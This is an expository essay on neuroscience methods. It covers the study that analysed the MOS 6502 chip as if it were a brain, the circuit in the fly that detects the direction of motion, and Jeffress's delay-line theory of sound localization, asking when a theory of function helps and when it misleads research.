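Arguments about how to study brains are hard to settle because nobody knows how a brain works. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the resulting circular problem: neuroscientists need complete data to test their analysis methods, but they need working methods to tell whether complete data would be worth having. He and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by studying a computer chip as if it were an animal. They could measure everything in the chip and compare each finding with its actual design.

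### The chip and its simulator

The Atari Video Game System, the Commodore 64 and the Apple I all ran on the MOS 6502 or a nearly identical version of it. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds the contents of two registers, which store eight bits each, and the chip keeps the result. Jonas and Kording wanted their analyses to lead towards a description like this one, which explains the chip in terms of instructions, registers and adders and hardly mentions individual transistors.

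The Visual6502 team had already recovered the wiring from the physical chip, much as neuroscientists recover a connectome. They dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through light microscopes in 72 tiles, and traced the layers with software and human labelling, which identified 3,510 transistors. They could not photograph the layer that marks another 1,018 transistors, which hold a wire high unless something else pulls it low, so they inferred their positions from the surrounding circuit. The netlist therefore depended partly on knowing how such circuits work.

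The resulting simulator computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they called the chip's "behaviors". Nobody played the games, because the simulator was far too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

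### Wiring and lesions

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" started with the chip's netlist. It used an algorithm from the same researchers' earlier work, which sorts the parts of a network into types by their connections and the distances between them, to analyze a region with three registers. One type consisted of transistors that hold a bit from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly served as inverters, and another controlled when the registers could exchange data with a shared set of wires.

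These groups correspond to real differences in what the transistors do, so the analysis partly succeeded. But Jonas and Kording could name the groups only because they had the chip's design. All 3,510 transistors are physically of one type, so a biologist who took the groups for different types of cell would be wrong. The sorting also does not show how the registers contribute to a calculation.

Next they damaged the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each transistor's input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

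| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The 186 transistors whose loss stops only one of the three games are the easiest to misinterpret. No transistor can be specialized for Donkey Kong, because the chip's designers finished it years before anyone wrote the game. But a researcher used to studying brain damage might conclude that a transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong if a lesion there stops that game and not the other two.

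The adder shows how such a result can arise. Suppose lesioning one transistor holds the carry out of the 8s column at 0. The chip still gets 35 for 33 + 2, which doesn't need that carry, but it gets 51 instead of 67 for 39 + 28, which does. If Donkey Kong has to add 39 and 28 while it starts up, and the other games only do sums that don't need the carry, the lesion will stop Donkey Kong alone. The transistor's function is still to help carry in every program, and a fourth game might need it too.

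The measurement correctly shows that one game needs the transistor, but it is a mistake to treat this as a fact about what the transistor does. A blog post quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016) calls this mistake "false functional inference".

The list also depends on the kind of damage. A transistor that is stuck on often holds a wire low, which does no harm if the wire would have been low anyway. If Jonas and Kording had forced the transistors off instead, they would probably have got a different list.

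Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined another weakness, damaging only one part at a time. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. It plays badly but better than chance, averaging 337 points against 148 for random moves. When they silenced single units, two input units seemed to matter most and a unit called node 0 seemed hardly to matter. Yet cutting node 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection.

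They then silenced units in many random combinations and calculated each unit's Shapley value, the average difference it makes when it joins different groups of working units. For example, if a network scores 100 when either of two units works and 0 when neither does, silencing just one leaves the score at 100, so each looks useless. But when the units are added one at a time, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, node 0 was the most important unit in the network they studied.

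The same approach might improve the lesion map of the 6502, although the chip has more than six million pairs of transistors, not counting larger groups. But it would still only rank transistors by how much each game depends on them, and a high rank for a transistor in the adder would not show that the chip adds.

### Recordings of the chip at work

The remaining analyses treated the chip's activity as if it came from a brain. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, then compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors had strong preferences, and some responded most to one particular brightness. The chip's design shows that none of the five transistors they plotted is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness, although a cell that responded the same way in a visual area of a brain would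 look like a brightness detector. The transistors probably looked selective because the chip ran different code at different stages of the game, when the pixels also happened to be brighter or darker.

They also looked at how 64 of the transistors fired together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but the transistors did not seem to be working independently. Shuffling the data in a way that makes no difference to independent transistors greatly changed the number that fired together.

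A single XOR gate can produce weak correlations between pairs of wires and strong dependence across the group. If its inputs A and B are independent random bits, and S is A XOR B, then no two of the three wires are correlated. But only four of the eight possible joint states ever occur, because any two of the bits determine the third. Neuroscientists have also found weak pairwise correlations and strong group correlations among neurons, and they often hope to use these patterns to learn how neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics, although its interactions are very simple.

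Many brain recordings pick up the combined activity of a whole region, so Jonas and Kording averaged the transistor switching within each of several areas of the chip. The averages looked quite like brain signals. Each area had its own rhythms, and the strength of the fluctuations fell with frequency according to a rough power law. Some neuroscientists treat such a power law as a sign that a brain keeps itself at a critical point between order and disorder, and they study rhythms for clues to how regions communicate. The chip's particular rhythms are by-products of the program's repetitive work, and they arise even though every transistor is of the same type.

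To find out which areas influence which, they used Granger causality, a method that many neuroscientists apply to such averages. It compares two predictions of an area's activity Y. One uses only Y's own past, and the other also uses the past of another area X. If the errors have variances V₁ and V₂, a common measure of the influence of X on Y is

G = ln(V₁/V₂)

If X's past is no help, the variances are equal and G is 0. If it cuts the variance from 4 to 1, G is about 1.4. The version that Jonas and Kording used also allows for the past of the other areas. They gave the method a head start by placing each area inside a known module of the chip. It still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, including these:

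| Finding | What the design shows |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong | Wrong, because they work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers during Pitfall | Wrong, because it does |

In a paper about a brain, all four would look equally believable. The two parts of the decoder may have seemed to communicate because both were responding to the same instructions.

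Finally, they searched the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once for a few patterns that could account for most of it. The method approximates a table of every transistor's activity over time by the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One gives the strength of each pattern at each moment, and the other gives how much each transistor takes part in each pattern. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

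This was probably the researchers' best result, but it depended heavily on the list of 25 signals. Without the list, they would have had six unlabelled curves. Someone might have recognized a clock from its regularity, but would also have had to watch the memory to identify the read-write signal. Neither signal shows how the chip adds two numbers or determines its next step.

### Searching for an adder

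Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious help would have been better theories. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They add that the search would require a strong understanding of binary and a way to control a small region's inputs and outputs separately from the rest of the chip, as neuroscientists do with a slice of brain tissue.

The sum and carry of a one-bit adder are two of the 2⁸, or 256, possible functions of three bits. Someone who understands binary addition knows which two to look for, while someone with no theory has no reason to look for one rather than another. The 6502 has 1,904 connecting wires (Wang and Kording, 2022, *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*), so there are about 1.15 billion ways to choose three of them as inputs. A computer could check them all, and the netlist would rule out most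 of them because the wires don't meet at the same gates.

The chip works on eight bits at a time, so the investigator would also expect eight such circuits in a row, each passing a carry to the next. One match could be a coincidence, but a chain of eight almost certainly would not be. The investigator could then test the whole chain. Two eight-bit numbers and a starting carry have 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations, and the rules of binary addition predict the output for each. A game might never use some of these combinations, so it would help to control the inputs directly.

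This example supports the function-first view, but not the claim that investigators need an account of the whole. Jonas and Kording already knew that the chip ran games, and this helped them very little. They needed an idea of how the chip represents numbers and what parts it might contain. Lazebnik and Brown asked for the same kind of theory in their stories about the radio and the computer.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests working upwards from the parts instead. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn how it works, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates. Larger circuits would come next, and the netlist would show how they fit together. This might well work on a chip, because an experimenter can list all eight outputs of a three-input circuit before knowing that it is useful for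 adding. The hard part is deciding which transistors belong to one circuit. Benster thinks this would be much harder in a brain, where nobody knows what the modules are or whether that kind of hierarchy exists.

None of the seven analyses worked upwards in this way, although the simulator would have allowed it. Jonas and Kording wanted to test methods that neuroscientists already used. Their results show that those methods are poor at explaining a chip, not that complete data about a chip cannot explain it.

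### Was it a fair test?

The two researchers answered questions from Reddit users in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (PLOSScienceWednesday, 2017). Jonas said one critic had told him the paper simply showed he was a bad experimentalist, while many others agreed with his criticism of every method except the one they used.

The first critic had a point. The games only started up, nobody pressed a button, and no experiment changed one feature of a game while leaving the others alone. For example, if Jonas and Kording had changed only the colour of an alien, the transistors that seemed tuned to a certain brightness would probably no longer have stood out. They recorded every transistor, but only while the chip did a small part of what it could do. Medical Xpress' *Classic video game system used to improve understanding of the brain* (2017) also notes that they did not try all the existing methods.

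Jonas and Kording admit most of this. They describe their work as a check on the "naïve use" of common methods, and say that lesions would have been more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. In their defence, they say that neuroscientists face the same problem. Even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement at once, and experimenters can rarely isolate one of them. This is a good reason to distrust many conclusions about brains, but it doesn't show what a skilful experimenter could learn from complete data.

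Another questioner asked whether a chip, with its limited range of behaviour, was a suitable substitute for an animal. Jonas replied that a microprocessor can in principle run any program. This is true, but it makes the lesion experiment less relevant to brains. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, outside the processor, so there is no reason to expect a transistor devoted to the game. In a brain, though, much of what an animal has learned is stored in the same synapses that process its perceptions, and part of a songbird's brain may really be specialized for song. Jonas and Kording concede that brain areas may be more strongly modular than the chip, but warn that this could be an illusion, since cells within one area often respond in very different ways.

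Benster makes a similar point about lesions. A damaged chip tends either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain often changes behaviour slightly, and the change may be informative. He describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. Some of the fish swam less vigorously, as expected. But damage to one area that seemed important for swimming made the fish swim more often. So the extra detail in the behaviour does not necessarily make a lesion easier to interpret.

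Jonas and Kording mainly reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. The chip is smaller and has fewer modules, its parts are all alike, and it does exactly the same thing every time. Jonas also said in the Reddit discussion that the biggest problem with brain lesions is that brains recover and reorganize, which chips don't do. He and Kording see little reason to trust the methods on brains if they fail on the chip.

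This is reasonable for lesions and Granger causality, but less so for averages. If groups of neurons carry the same signal, as Koene suggested, then averaging over a region may remove noise and leave the signal. But neighbouring transistors may be doing unrelated jobs, so averaging them mixes activity that an investigator needs to keep separate. A method could therefore fail on the chip and still be useful on a brain.

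The methods failed on a machine that is certainly a computer. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* raises the possibility of a deeper problem, that the brain may not be a computer at all. But if brains work on some other principle, that is no reason to think the same methods would work better on them.

### A second attempt with newer methods

Kording later returned to the simulator with Xinyue Wang to see whether better analysis could at least discover which transistors influence which. The netlist lists connections but not which end is the cause, so Wang and Kording got the correct answers by changing one transistor at a time and recording which others behaved differently during the next half-tick of the clock. They repeated this at 320 points in the run.

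The influences also changed over time. One transistor had no effect on any other when it was tested, despite its connections. Another, which acts on the chip's clock wire, affected a large part of the chip at one moment and almost nothing at another. A transistor that is off blocks any signal that reaches it, so a wire can matter in one step of a program but not in the next.

Wang and Kording then tried to recover the influences from recordings alone. They compared standard methods with an artificial neural network, which they trained on half of the transistors, using the influences found in their experiments, and tested on the other half. The scores below are average precision, which is roughly the share of real influences among the pairs a method picks out, averaged as it picks more pairs. A perfect score is 1. In the first stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a real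 influence, so random guessing would score about 0.01.

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The network did much better, and it also worked on two games that were not in its training data. But training it required the results of a very large number of experiments on the same chip, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. Even a network with a perfect score would produce only a list of which transistors affect which. The list would be a useful addition to the netlist, but someone would still have to discover that some of those transistors form an adder.

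Other researchers have adopted the idea of testing methods on systems people already understand. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) includes the 6502 simulator in its survey of data for testing programs that look for causes. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same kind of check for tinnitus research.

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, thinks the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, rather than data. He may be right, but the study can't show this because Jonas and Kording did not give a second group such a theory to see whether it did better. Their remark about adders is an untested suggestion.

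### A perfect copy of an unexplained chip

The netlist was enough to copy the chip perfectly, though it explained little about how the chip works. Jonas and Kording say their paper would have been impossible without it, and they are careful not to call connectomes useless. Their study partly supports both sides of the earlier argument. Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson are right that someone can copy a system by simulating its parts, at least when the system is a digital chip. But running the copy and recording everything in it did not produce an explanation, even though Jonas and Kording could repeat any experiment as often as they liked. Haspel and colleagues hope that a simulated worm will make the real one easier to explain, but the chip study suggests they will need more than the simulation.

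The chip was also unusually easy to copy. Engineers already knew the rule a transistor follows and had designed the chip so that other effects would not influence its behavior, whereas neuroscientists still lack such a rule for most neurons. An ordinary simulation of Thompson's evolved circuit, which was also electronic, did not work.

A better experiment would use a chip that nobody involved had seen before. Several teams would receive its complete netlist, recordings of its activity and a simulator, and could run any test they liked. Half the teams would also learn what the chip was for and how it represented numbers. After a fixed time, every team would predict the chip's output for new programs without running the simulator, and say which transistors to change to make the chip subtract instead of add.

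If the teams without the extra information succeeded, the strong form of the function-first view would be false, at least for chips. If they succeeded but took ten times as long as the informed teams, the weak form would be right, and the difference would finally measure how much a functional account helps. If only the informed teams succeeded, repeatedly and on different chips, the strong form would be much more plausible, although a cleverer team without the information might still disprove it.

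The chips would need to have unfamiliar designs. An engineer who recognizes an adder from a textbook knows what it does without being told, and the 6502 is now too well documented to use. The teams would also have to try something like Thompson's circuit, because a method that relies on clean bits might work on every ordinary chip and tell neuroscientists very little about brains.

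## Whether a theory of function helps or misleads: motion detection and sound localization

Jonas and Kording could only suggest that a theory of adders would have helped them search their chip. Neuroscientists have come closer to testing this idea on real nervous systems, because in two cases they had a precise theory decades before they could examine the circuit. One theory explains how insects detect the direction of motion, and the other how animals locate sounds. In both, the nervous system delays one signal and compares it with another. The motion theory helped researchers interpret the fly's wiring, although they then had to revise the theory to fit what they found. The hearing theory fits the barn owl well but is probably wrong about mammals.

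### A detector inferred from beetles

A light-sensitive cell in a fly's eye responds the same way to a bar moving left as to one moving right. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, explain that to extract the direction, a circuit has to take signals from at least two points in the image, delay one relative to the other, and combine them in some way other than adding them. Adding them would give the same total over time for both directions.

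Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed such a circuit in 1956 by studying behaviour. They put a beetle on a spherical maze full of forks and analysed its tendency to turn left or right when it saw moving patterns. Their explanation was an array of small detectors, each of which compares the brightness A and B at two neighbouring points:

R = A(t − d)B(t) − A(t)B(t − d)

Here t is the time and d is the delay. (The original model has a filter that smears a signal out over time instead of an exact delay.) Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, put the angle between neighbouring facets of a fruit fly's eye at 4.8°, so an edge moving at 30° a second takes 160 milliseconds to get from one to the next. Suppose that d is 100 milliseconds, and that A and B change from 0 to 1 when a bright edge reaches them and then stay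 at 1:

| | Edge moves from A to B | Edge moves from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes 1 | at 0 ms | at 160 ms |
| B becomes 1 | at 160 ms | at 0 ms |
| A(t − d)B(t) becomes 1 | at 160 ms | at 260 ms |
| A(t)B(t − d) becomes 1 | at 260 ms | at 160 ms |
| R from 160 to 260 ms | +1 | −1 |

At all other times R is 0. It is also 0 if the whole scene brightens at once, because A and B are then equal and the two products cancel.

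The equation also makes a surprising prediction about moving stripes. If s is the angle between the two points, λ the width of one light stripe plus one dark one, and f the number of such pairs that pass each second, the average response is proportional to

sin(2πs/λ) × sin(2πfd)

For a given set of stripes, this is largest when f is 1/(4d), which is 2.5 pairs a second in the example. The best speed is therefore 50° a second when λ is 20° and 100° a second when λ is 40°. A detector that measured speed would have the same best speed for both. Borst and colleagues report that the responses of large motion-sensitive cells in the fly's brain depend on f and on contrast as the model predicts.

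In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a rival detector to explain their recordings from the rabbit's retina. To favour motion from A to B, it passes on the signal from A unless a delayed signal from B arrives at the same moment and vetoes it. An edge moving from A to B reaches A first, so A's signal gets through, but an edge moving from B to A triggers the veto. The veto suppresses the response to motion from B to A, whereas Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication amplifies the response to motion from A to B.

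### A catalogue of silent cells

Researchers looking for the detector in the fly already had a good list of parts. Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Domingo Sánchez drew the cells now called T4 and T5 in 1915, and later anatomists described almost every type of cell between the eye and the large motion-sensitive cells. One column of the medulla, a region on this route that processes the image point by point, contains more than 60 types. But the cells were too small for electrodes, so nobody knew how most of them responded to light. Borst and colleagues say the detector became the "holy grail of fly motion vision" and researchers made little progress towards it for many decades.

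New genetic tools, rather than a better theory or a better map, ended the delay. Geneticists developed ways to make one chosen type of cell light up when it was active, or to block its output. In 2013 Maisak and colleagues used the first method to watch T4 and T5 cells while flies looked at moving stripes. Each type had four subtypes, and each subtype responded to motion in one direction: up, down, forwards or backwards. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. When the researchers blocked T4, the large motion-sensitive cells and the flies themselves stopped responding to bright edges, and blocking T5 did the same for dark edges.

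The 1956 equation was more useful after this discovery than in making it. Anatomists already suspected T4 and T5 because of their location, and because an earlier method of staining active tissue had shown a different layer of their endings for each direction of motion. To confirm this, researchers had to know that flies respond to motion, but they needed no knowledge of delays or multiplication. According to vision-research.eu's *Motional layers in the brain* (2013), Borst's team next wanted to find the neurons that supply T4 and T5, because Reichardt's theory required one of the two signals to arrive late.

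### Two inputs that became eight

Another team was already tracing those neurons with an electron microscope. Takemura, Bharioke and colleagues (2013), in *A visual motion detection circuit suggested by Drosophila connectomics*, reconstructed 379 neurons and found two types, Mi1 and Tm3, that carried signals about brightness to T4. They calculated which part of the image each type covered for a given T4 cell. The centres of the two areas were slightly offset, and in about 70% of cases the offset lined up with the T4 cell's preferred direction. Mi1 and Tm3 therefore looked like A and B. Without a theory of motion detection, nobody would have had much reason to calculate such a small offset.

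But the two types did not fit either detector. Recordings in 2014 showed that Mi1's response peaked about 15 milliseconds after Tm3's, the opposite of the order Hassenstein and Reichardt's model required. The order fit Barlow and Levick's model, but in that model one input excites and the other inhibits, and both types seem to excite. The delay was also too short. By the formula for stripes, a 15-millisecond delay would give the strongest response at about 17 pairs of stripes a second, while T4 responds best to about one.

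Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017) reexamined the circuit with a better microscope in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection*. They reconstructed seven neighbouring columns, where the earlier study had fully reconstructed only one, and spent about 10,000 hours marking synapses and correcting errors by hand. They found eight types of input to T4. Mi1 and Tm3 supplied about half of the synapses, and Mi4, Mi9 and C3 supplied about a quarter. The earlier study had found only a handful of synapses from each of the last three types because many of them lie at the edges of T4's branches, outside the single column. The team could neither confirm nor rule out the shift between Mi1 and Tm3, and found it "difficult to uphold" their earlier conclusion that this shift was the core of the detector.

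Because researchers expected two inputs, they may have found the early answer more convincing than the evidence justified. However, the main fault was in the data, since the first reconstruction had missed most of the other inputs. The theory also helped expose the mistake, because it set requirements for timing and sign that researchers could check.

In the complete map, the inputs to a T4 cell lie in a clear order. The cell's branches extend towards the side from which motion in its preferred direction arrives. Mi9 connects at the far tips, Mi1 and Tm3 along the middle, and Mi4, C3 and a large cell called CT1 at the base. Mi1 and Tm3 respond quickly to a change in light, then their responses fade. Mi9 and Mi4 respond more slowly and keep responding. None of these inputs prefers a direction, so the comparison must take place in T4. The order of the synapses is visible without any knowledge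 of motion detectors, but it takes a theory in which one side of the comparison is delayed to see why the order matters.

### Both theories in one cell

By then, Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) had tested the two detectors against each other in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*. They used a telescope to shine light onto single points of the fly's visual grid while they recorded calcium, a stand-in for output, from one T4 cell. First they flashed two neighbouring points separately and added the responses. Then they flashed the points one after the other to mimic motion. If the cell amplifies motion in its preferred direction, the sequence in that direction should produce a larger response than the sum. If the cell suppresses motion in the opposite direction, the reverse sequence should produce a smaller response than the sum.

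On the side of the cell's field of view where motion in its preferred direction enters, an earlier flash strengthened the response to a later one. On the opposite side, an earlier flash weakened that response. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, found the same two effects in all four subtypes of both T4 and T5. They proposed a detector with three inputs, in which a delayed signal from one side multiplies the central signal and a delayed signal from the other side divides it.

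Haag and colleagues also simulated detectors that had only one of the two effects. At the level of T4, these responded almost as strongly to the wrong direction as to the right one. But the large motion-sensitive cells subtract the signals of opposite detectors, and after that subtraction the simulated detectors did as well as those with both effects. For decades, much of the support for Hassenstein and Reichardt's model had come from these large cells and from behaviour. Both did agree with the model, but neither could be used to tell which kind of detector the fly had.

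### How one neuron multiplies

It was unclear how a neuron could multiply its inputs. In *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision*, Borst (2018) proposed an answer based on the wiring. Mi9 is active in the dark and goes quiet when light reaches it. If Mi9 inhibits T4, a bright edge moving in the preferred direction removes this inhibition just before the excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 arrives.

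Groschner and colleagues tested the idea by recording voltages from T4 and five of its input types in living flies. In the dark, glutamate from Mi9 keeps chloride channels in the T4 cell open, so much of any incoming current leaks away through them. When the channels close, the cell's resistance rises, and the same current produces a larger change in voltage. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the cell responded. It did not rise in this way for motion in the opposite direction or for dark edges.

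In their model, the cell's voltage is an average of the voltages towards which the different channels pull it, weighted by how much current each kind of channel lets through (its conductance g):

V = Σ gE / Σ g

The excitatory channels pull the cell's voltage towards −21 millivolts, and the glutamate channels pull it towards −71. As a simplified example, suppose the cell's permanently open channels also pull towards −71, and that the conductances are 1 for these channels, 1 for the excitatory channels when active, and 2 for the glutamate channels when open.

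| | Glutamate channels open | Glutamate channels closed |
|---|---|---|
| No excitation | −71 mV | −71 mV |
| Excitation | −58.5 mV | −46 mV |

Excitation alone raises the voltage by 12.5 millivolts, and closing the glutamate channels alone doesn't change it. Together they raise it by 25 millivolts, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. The cell doesn't need a threshold or any special kind of channel to do this.

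When the researchers genetically removed the glutamate channel, T4 cells became less selective. Their response to an edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction rose from 73% to 90% of the maximum. The flies turned too strongly in response to bright edges and could no longer keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked. The name "enhancement" does not quite fit the voltage recordings, because Groschner and colleagues found that the channel mainly reduced responses to other directions and did not boost the preferred one. Earlier voltage recordings had shown no enhancement either, and one team had suggested that it appears only when the cell converts voltage into a calcium signal.

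T5 cells must get the same result in another way, because their input on the preferred side releases acetylcholine instead of glutamate, and they have this chloride channel only at their output end. The three-input rule therefore describes both types of cell even though different components carry it out, much as one function table describes three versions of the 7404.

### What the wiring changed

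Learning the wiring also changed what researchers thought the subtraction in the 1956 equation was for. In the equation, each detector subtracts its own mirror image, but in the fly, each T4 or T5 cell computes one direction once, and separate neurons turn its output into inhibition for the large cells that prefer the opposite direction. Researchers had thought the subtraction improved a poor directional signal, but T4 and T5 already provide a good one. When researchers silenced the neurons that deliver this inhibition, the large cells began to respond to patterns that contain movement in opposite directions, such as the outward flow that a fly sees when it moves forwards. The subtraction apparently helps the fly to tell one kind of self-motion from another.

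Neuroscientists differ on how much credit the wiring deserves. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025) credits reconstructions of a small piece of the fly's visual system with transforming the field and launching a decade of experiments. The review *Connectomes* (2026) treats motion detection as an example of what researchers achieved with physiology and genetics before connectomics. Both are partly right, since researchers identified T4 and T5 through recordings, while the reconstructions showed which inputs to test and where they connect. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), a network with the fly's wiring, trained on a visual task, also relied on the timing of inhibition from Mi4.

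The account of motion detection is still incomplete. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* (2026) reports that blocking either C3 or a related cell, C2, made T4 less selective for direction, and that blocking both reduced its selectivity further. C2 and C3 carry signals back towards the eye, but neither classic detector includes feedback. *Machine learning discovers numerous new computational principles supporting elementary motion detection* (2026) describes many other ways a simple circuit could detect motion, so researchers who compared only the two classic detectors were unknowingly leaving out many alternatives.

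### A map of delays

Lloyd Jeffress's theory of hearing dates from 1948. Sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If the ears are 0.2 metres apart, sound travels at 343 metres a second and θ is the angle from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is approximately

Δt = (0.2/343) sin θ

A sound directly to one side reaches the nearer ear about 580 microseconds before the other. The difference is about 290 microseconds for a sound 30° from straight ahead and 10 for a sound at 1°. People can tell apart directions that differ by only a few degrees, so their brains must use differences of a few tens of microseconds, although a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond.

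Jeffress proposed that fibres from the two ears run past a row of neurons from opposite ends. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, which fires most when spikes from both ears arrive together. If a sound comes from the far right, spikes from the right ear start about 580 microseconds before those from the left. They coincide only at a neuron whose path from the right ear takes 580 microseconds longer than its path from the left, which would require about 3 millimetres of extra fibre at a conduction speed of 5 metres a second. The row is therefore a map in which the position of the most active neuron indicates the direction of the sound.

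The theory succeeded in two ways. First, *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* (2022) notes that models based on the theory predicted a variety of results from human listening tests. Second, in 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such an arrangement of fibres in the barn owl's nucleus laminaris, a part of the brainstem that compares the two ears. Jeffress had described the anatomy specifically enough for researchers to recognize it. According to *A novel concept for dynamic adjustment of auditory space* (2018), several studies of birds and crocodiles have confirmed his map.

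### Guinea pigs and gerbils

Mammals compare the arrival times of sound at the two ears in a different structure, the medial superior olive, and nobody has found the same arrangement there. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* (2018) summarizes the best-known contrary evidence, from recordings by McAlpine and colleagues in guinea pigs (2001) and Brand and colleagues in gerbils (2002). The neurons responded to a broad range of delays, and most responded best to a delay at or beyond the limit of what the animal's head could produce. The best delay also doesn't vary systematically with a neuron's position, which a map would require.

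Several studies found that neurons' best delays clustered around one eighth of a sound wave's cycle. For a tone of 250 cycles a second, this is 500 microseconds, but sound reaches ears 3 centimetres apart with a difference of at most about 87 microseconds. In Jeffress's theory, such a neuron would be useless to an animal with ears this close together, because it would represent a direction from which no sound can come.

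The neuron makes more sense if the brain compares two large groups, one in each hemisphere, and does not look for the most active neuron. Suppose that one group responds best when the right ear leads by an eighth of a cycle, and the other when the left ear does. If x is 2πfΔt, where f is now the frequency of the tone, simple curves for the two groups are

P = 1 + cos(x − π/4)

Q = 1 + cos(x + π/4)

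The difference P − Q is √2 sin x, which changes fastest around x = 0, where the sound is straight ahead. For the tone of 250 cycles a second and ears 0.2 metres apart, the values are:

| Direction of the sound | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 30° to the right | 1.95 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| 90° to the right | 1.99 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

This code depends on the slope of each curve, so the peak can lie outside the natural range. The subtraction has the same form as Hassenstein and Reichardt's, with two mirror-image comparisons and a result that changes sign with direction.

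Bouse and Vencovsky (2015), in *Two-channel models of medial and superior olive based on psychoacoustics*, trace the two-channel idea to the hearing researcher Georg von Békésy. *A hemispheric two-channel code* reports that such a model also explains why people hear a faint sound in noise more easily when the differences between the ears are not the same for the sound as for the noise. This weakens the case for Jeffress's delay lines in humans, because two groups of neurons can also produce listening results that had seemed to require them. It does not prove that people use two channels, because fits to listening tests once supported the delay lines too.

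Researchers also disagree about where the delays come from. *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis of the chicken nucleus laminaris* (2015) lists proposals including fibre length and insulation, precisely timed inhibition, delays within the inner ear, and synapses that act faster on one side than on the other. *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (2025) describes the existence of Jeffress's circuit in mammals as "still debated". It also cites experiments in which a drug that blocks inhibition made neurons in the medial superior olive lose their sensitivity to time differences, whereas the neurons in Jeffress's original scheme need only excitation. The map of delays is well established in birds, but most of the evidence from mammals is against it, and nobody has settled what mammals do instead.

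### When a theory guides measurement and when it biases it

The two cases differ partly in how much each theory specified. Any circuit that detects the direction of motion needs input from two points, a difference in timing and some non-linear combination, so researchers could keep these requirements when they replaced two inputs with three and found a different use for the subtraction. Jeffress's theory of sound localization also specified the circuit's layout, which made the theory easier to test and helped researchers recognize the owl's circuit, but hearing the direction of a sound does not require that layout. Anyone who extended the theory from owls to mammals was relying on an assumption about evolution as well as an account of function.

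A theory's close match with behaviour can make researchers too confident in it. Hassenstein and Reichardt's model matched the turning of insects, and Jeffress's matched human listening, but in each case a different mechanism could produce much the same results. Researchers made more progress when they measured something for which the competing theories predicted different results. Haag and colleagues could do this because they knew how each of two possible detectors would respond to the same pair of flashes. In the studies of hearing, the important step was to play delays longer than an animal would ever hear in nature, which revealed neurons that prefer them. Krakauer's advice to study natural behaviour worked well for electric fish, but here it would have kept researchers from finding these neurons, which were evidence against Jeffress's theory.

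Popular theories can also stay in use after the evidence has turned against them. In 2015, more than a decade after the recordings from guinea pigs and gerbils, Bouse and Vencovsky still described delay lines as the most widely used way to model the medial superior olive. Some modellers may have found them convenient. But a researcher who starts from a map will naturally ask which neuron is most active, and may overlook information in the slopes of the curves.

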